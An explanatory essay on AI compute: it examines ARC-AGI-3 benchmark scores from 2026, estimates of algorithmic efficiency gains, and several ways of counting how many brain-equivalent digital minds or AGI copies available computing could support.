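ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

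Carlsmith's estimate for the brain stayed at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s throughout those six months. Dividing a model's computing power by that number would not have indicated that scores were about to rise from almost zero to more than 60%.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from more computing and how much from better methods, because the two companies haven't published how much computing they used to train these models. Some of the gain may also have come from training on similar games, which could raise a model's score without improving its ability to learn other new things.

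Astra's results show that the software around a model can greatly affect its score. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard "harness", the program that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context, though it may have used a different amount of computing per game. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

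### What a fixed amount of computing buys

For models whose training compute is known, researchers can measure how much methods have improved. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 would take about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in 2026, or 1/64 as much.

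The estimate's 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so the saving over four years could be anywhere from about 11-fold to nearly 800-fold. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which isn't the same as how well they do a job.

The saving may also depend on a model's size. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Their experiments on small models, together with other published results, explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seemed to come from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with more computing. So a single figure for "algorithmic progress" probably overstates how much better methods help small models.

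Design affects how much computing a model needs. Large 4 would need 20 times as many FLOPs if it used all its parameters for every token. Mistral also seems to have improved the model during October. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the preview version scores 25 and takes 24.9 minutes per task, while the later version scores 26 in 15.0 minutes on its "high" setting and 23 in 11.3 minutes on "medium". Time is only a rough guide to computing, because it also depends on how busy the servers are.

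A machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could therefore do much more in 2026 than in 2012. If methods keep improving, it will be able to do still more, even though its computing speed relative to the brain's will be the same.

### Counting digital minds

Some people divide the world's computing power by the brain's to estimate how many digital minds or workers computers could support. Sharma starts from the electricity that data centres used in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁰ watts. Dividing by 1.3 removes cooling and other overheads. Sharma then assumes that 5% to 30% of the rest went to AI, at 10¹² FLOP per joule:

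(4.7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1.3) × (0.05 to 0.30) × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s

Dividing this by 10¹⁵ gives 1.8 million to 11 million brains, and dividing by 10¹⁷ gives 18,000 to 110,000. Sharma reports an overall range of about 10⁵ to 10⁷, but by this arithmetic the lower end should be about a fifth of that.

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain, so dividing by it gives a number of minds that the hardware could probably run with the right software and enough memory. Sharma misleadingly describes these totals as ceilings. Calculating a ceiling would require the minimum FLOP/s needed to match a brain, which nobody knows. The same hardware has enough arithmetic capacity for 180 million to 1.1 billion conversations with Large 4 at 100 tokens per second, but those aren't human-level minds either.

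The condition that the right software exists matters most. Open Philanthropy's summary of Carlsmith's report puts the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, that would have been enough computing power for 400 human-level minds in 2020, but nobody knew how to write the software for one.

*Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a different total. It asks how many copies of an AGI (an AI that can do nearly anything a human professional can) a developer could run on the computing it used for training. For a language model, the size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter for each token, and running takes two, so:

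number of copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (tokens per second × seconds of running)

The compute used to train a model on 15.5 trillion tokens would run about 25,000 copies of it for a year at 60 tokens per second each. The number would be lower if the chips spent more of their time waiting for memory than they did in training.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky gave a far higher figure, several hundred million copies running for a year. One way to get this figure is to assume that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The difference comes mostly from the training assumption. If human-level AI takes much more training than current models, its developer will already have enough computers to run very many copies.

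A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues for dividing all the world's computing, including home computers, by 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, rather than only the computing used for training. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid everyone else for computing, the commenter reasons, and stolen or leaked weights could soon be running everywhere. Another commenter replies that existing contracts would delay the purchases and customers would need time before spending money on the new AI, so the company might have only a small share of the world's computing for a while. The first commenter accepts that this could happen, but thinks events in that period would most likely not change what came afterwards.

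According to another comment, the first AI to transform the economy might be a large group of copies working together, none of which could do it alone. If a job takes a thousand copies, dividing by the computing that one copy needs overestimates the number of workers by a factor of a thousand.

Speed and price also complicate the count of workers. At Mistral AI's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, an hour of continuous writing at 60 tokens per second costs about 45 cents, plus the cost of whatever the model reads. That is far below a professional's wage, but an employer also has to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the work, which a calculation based on FLOP/s leaves out.

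Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. The system doesn't have to be conscious or match a human brain. Shiller expects demand, not computing, to determine how many digital minds there are, and estimates hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that spans several powers of ten.

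Even with a definition, it isn't obvious what to count. Shiller points out that one model on one group of chips might talk to a hundred people as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts roles, and so would call these a hundred minds. Counting models would give one, and dividing the chips' speed by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might give less than one.
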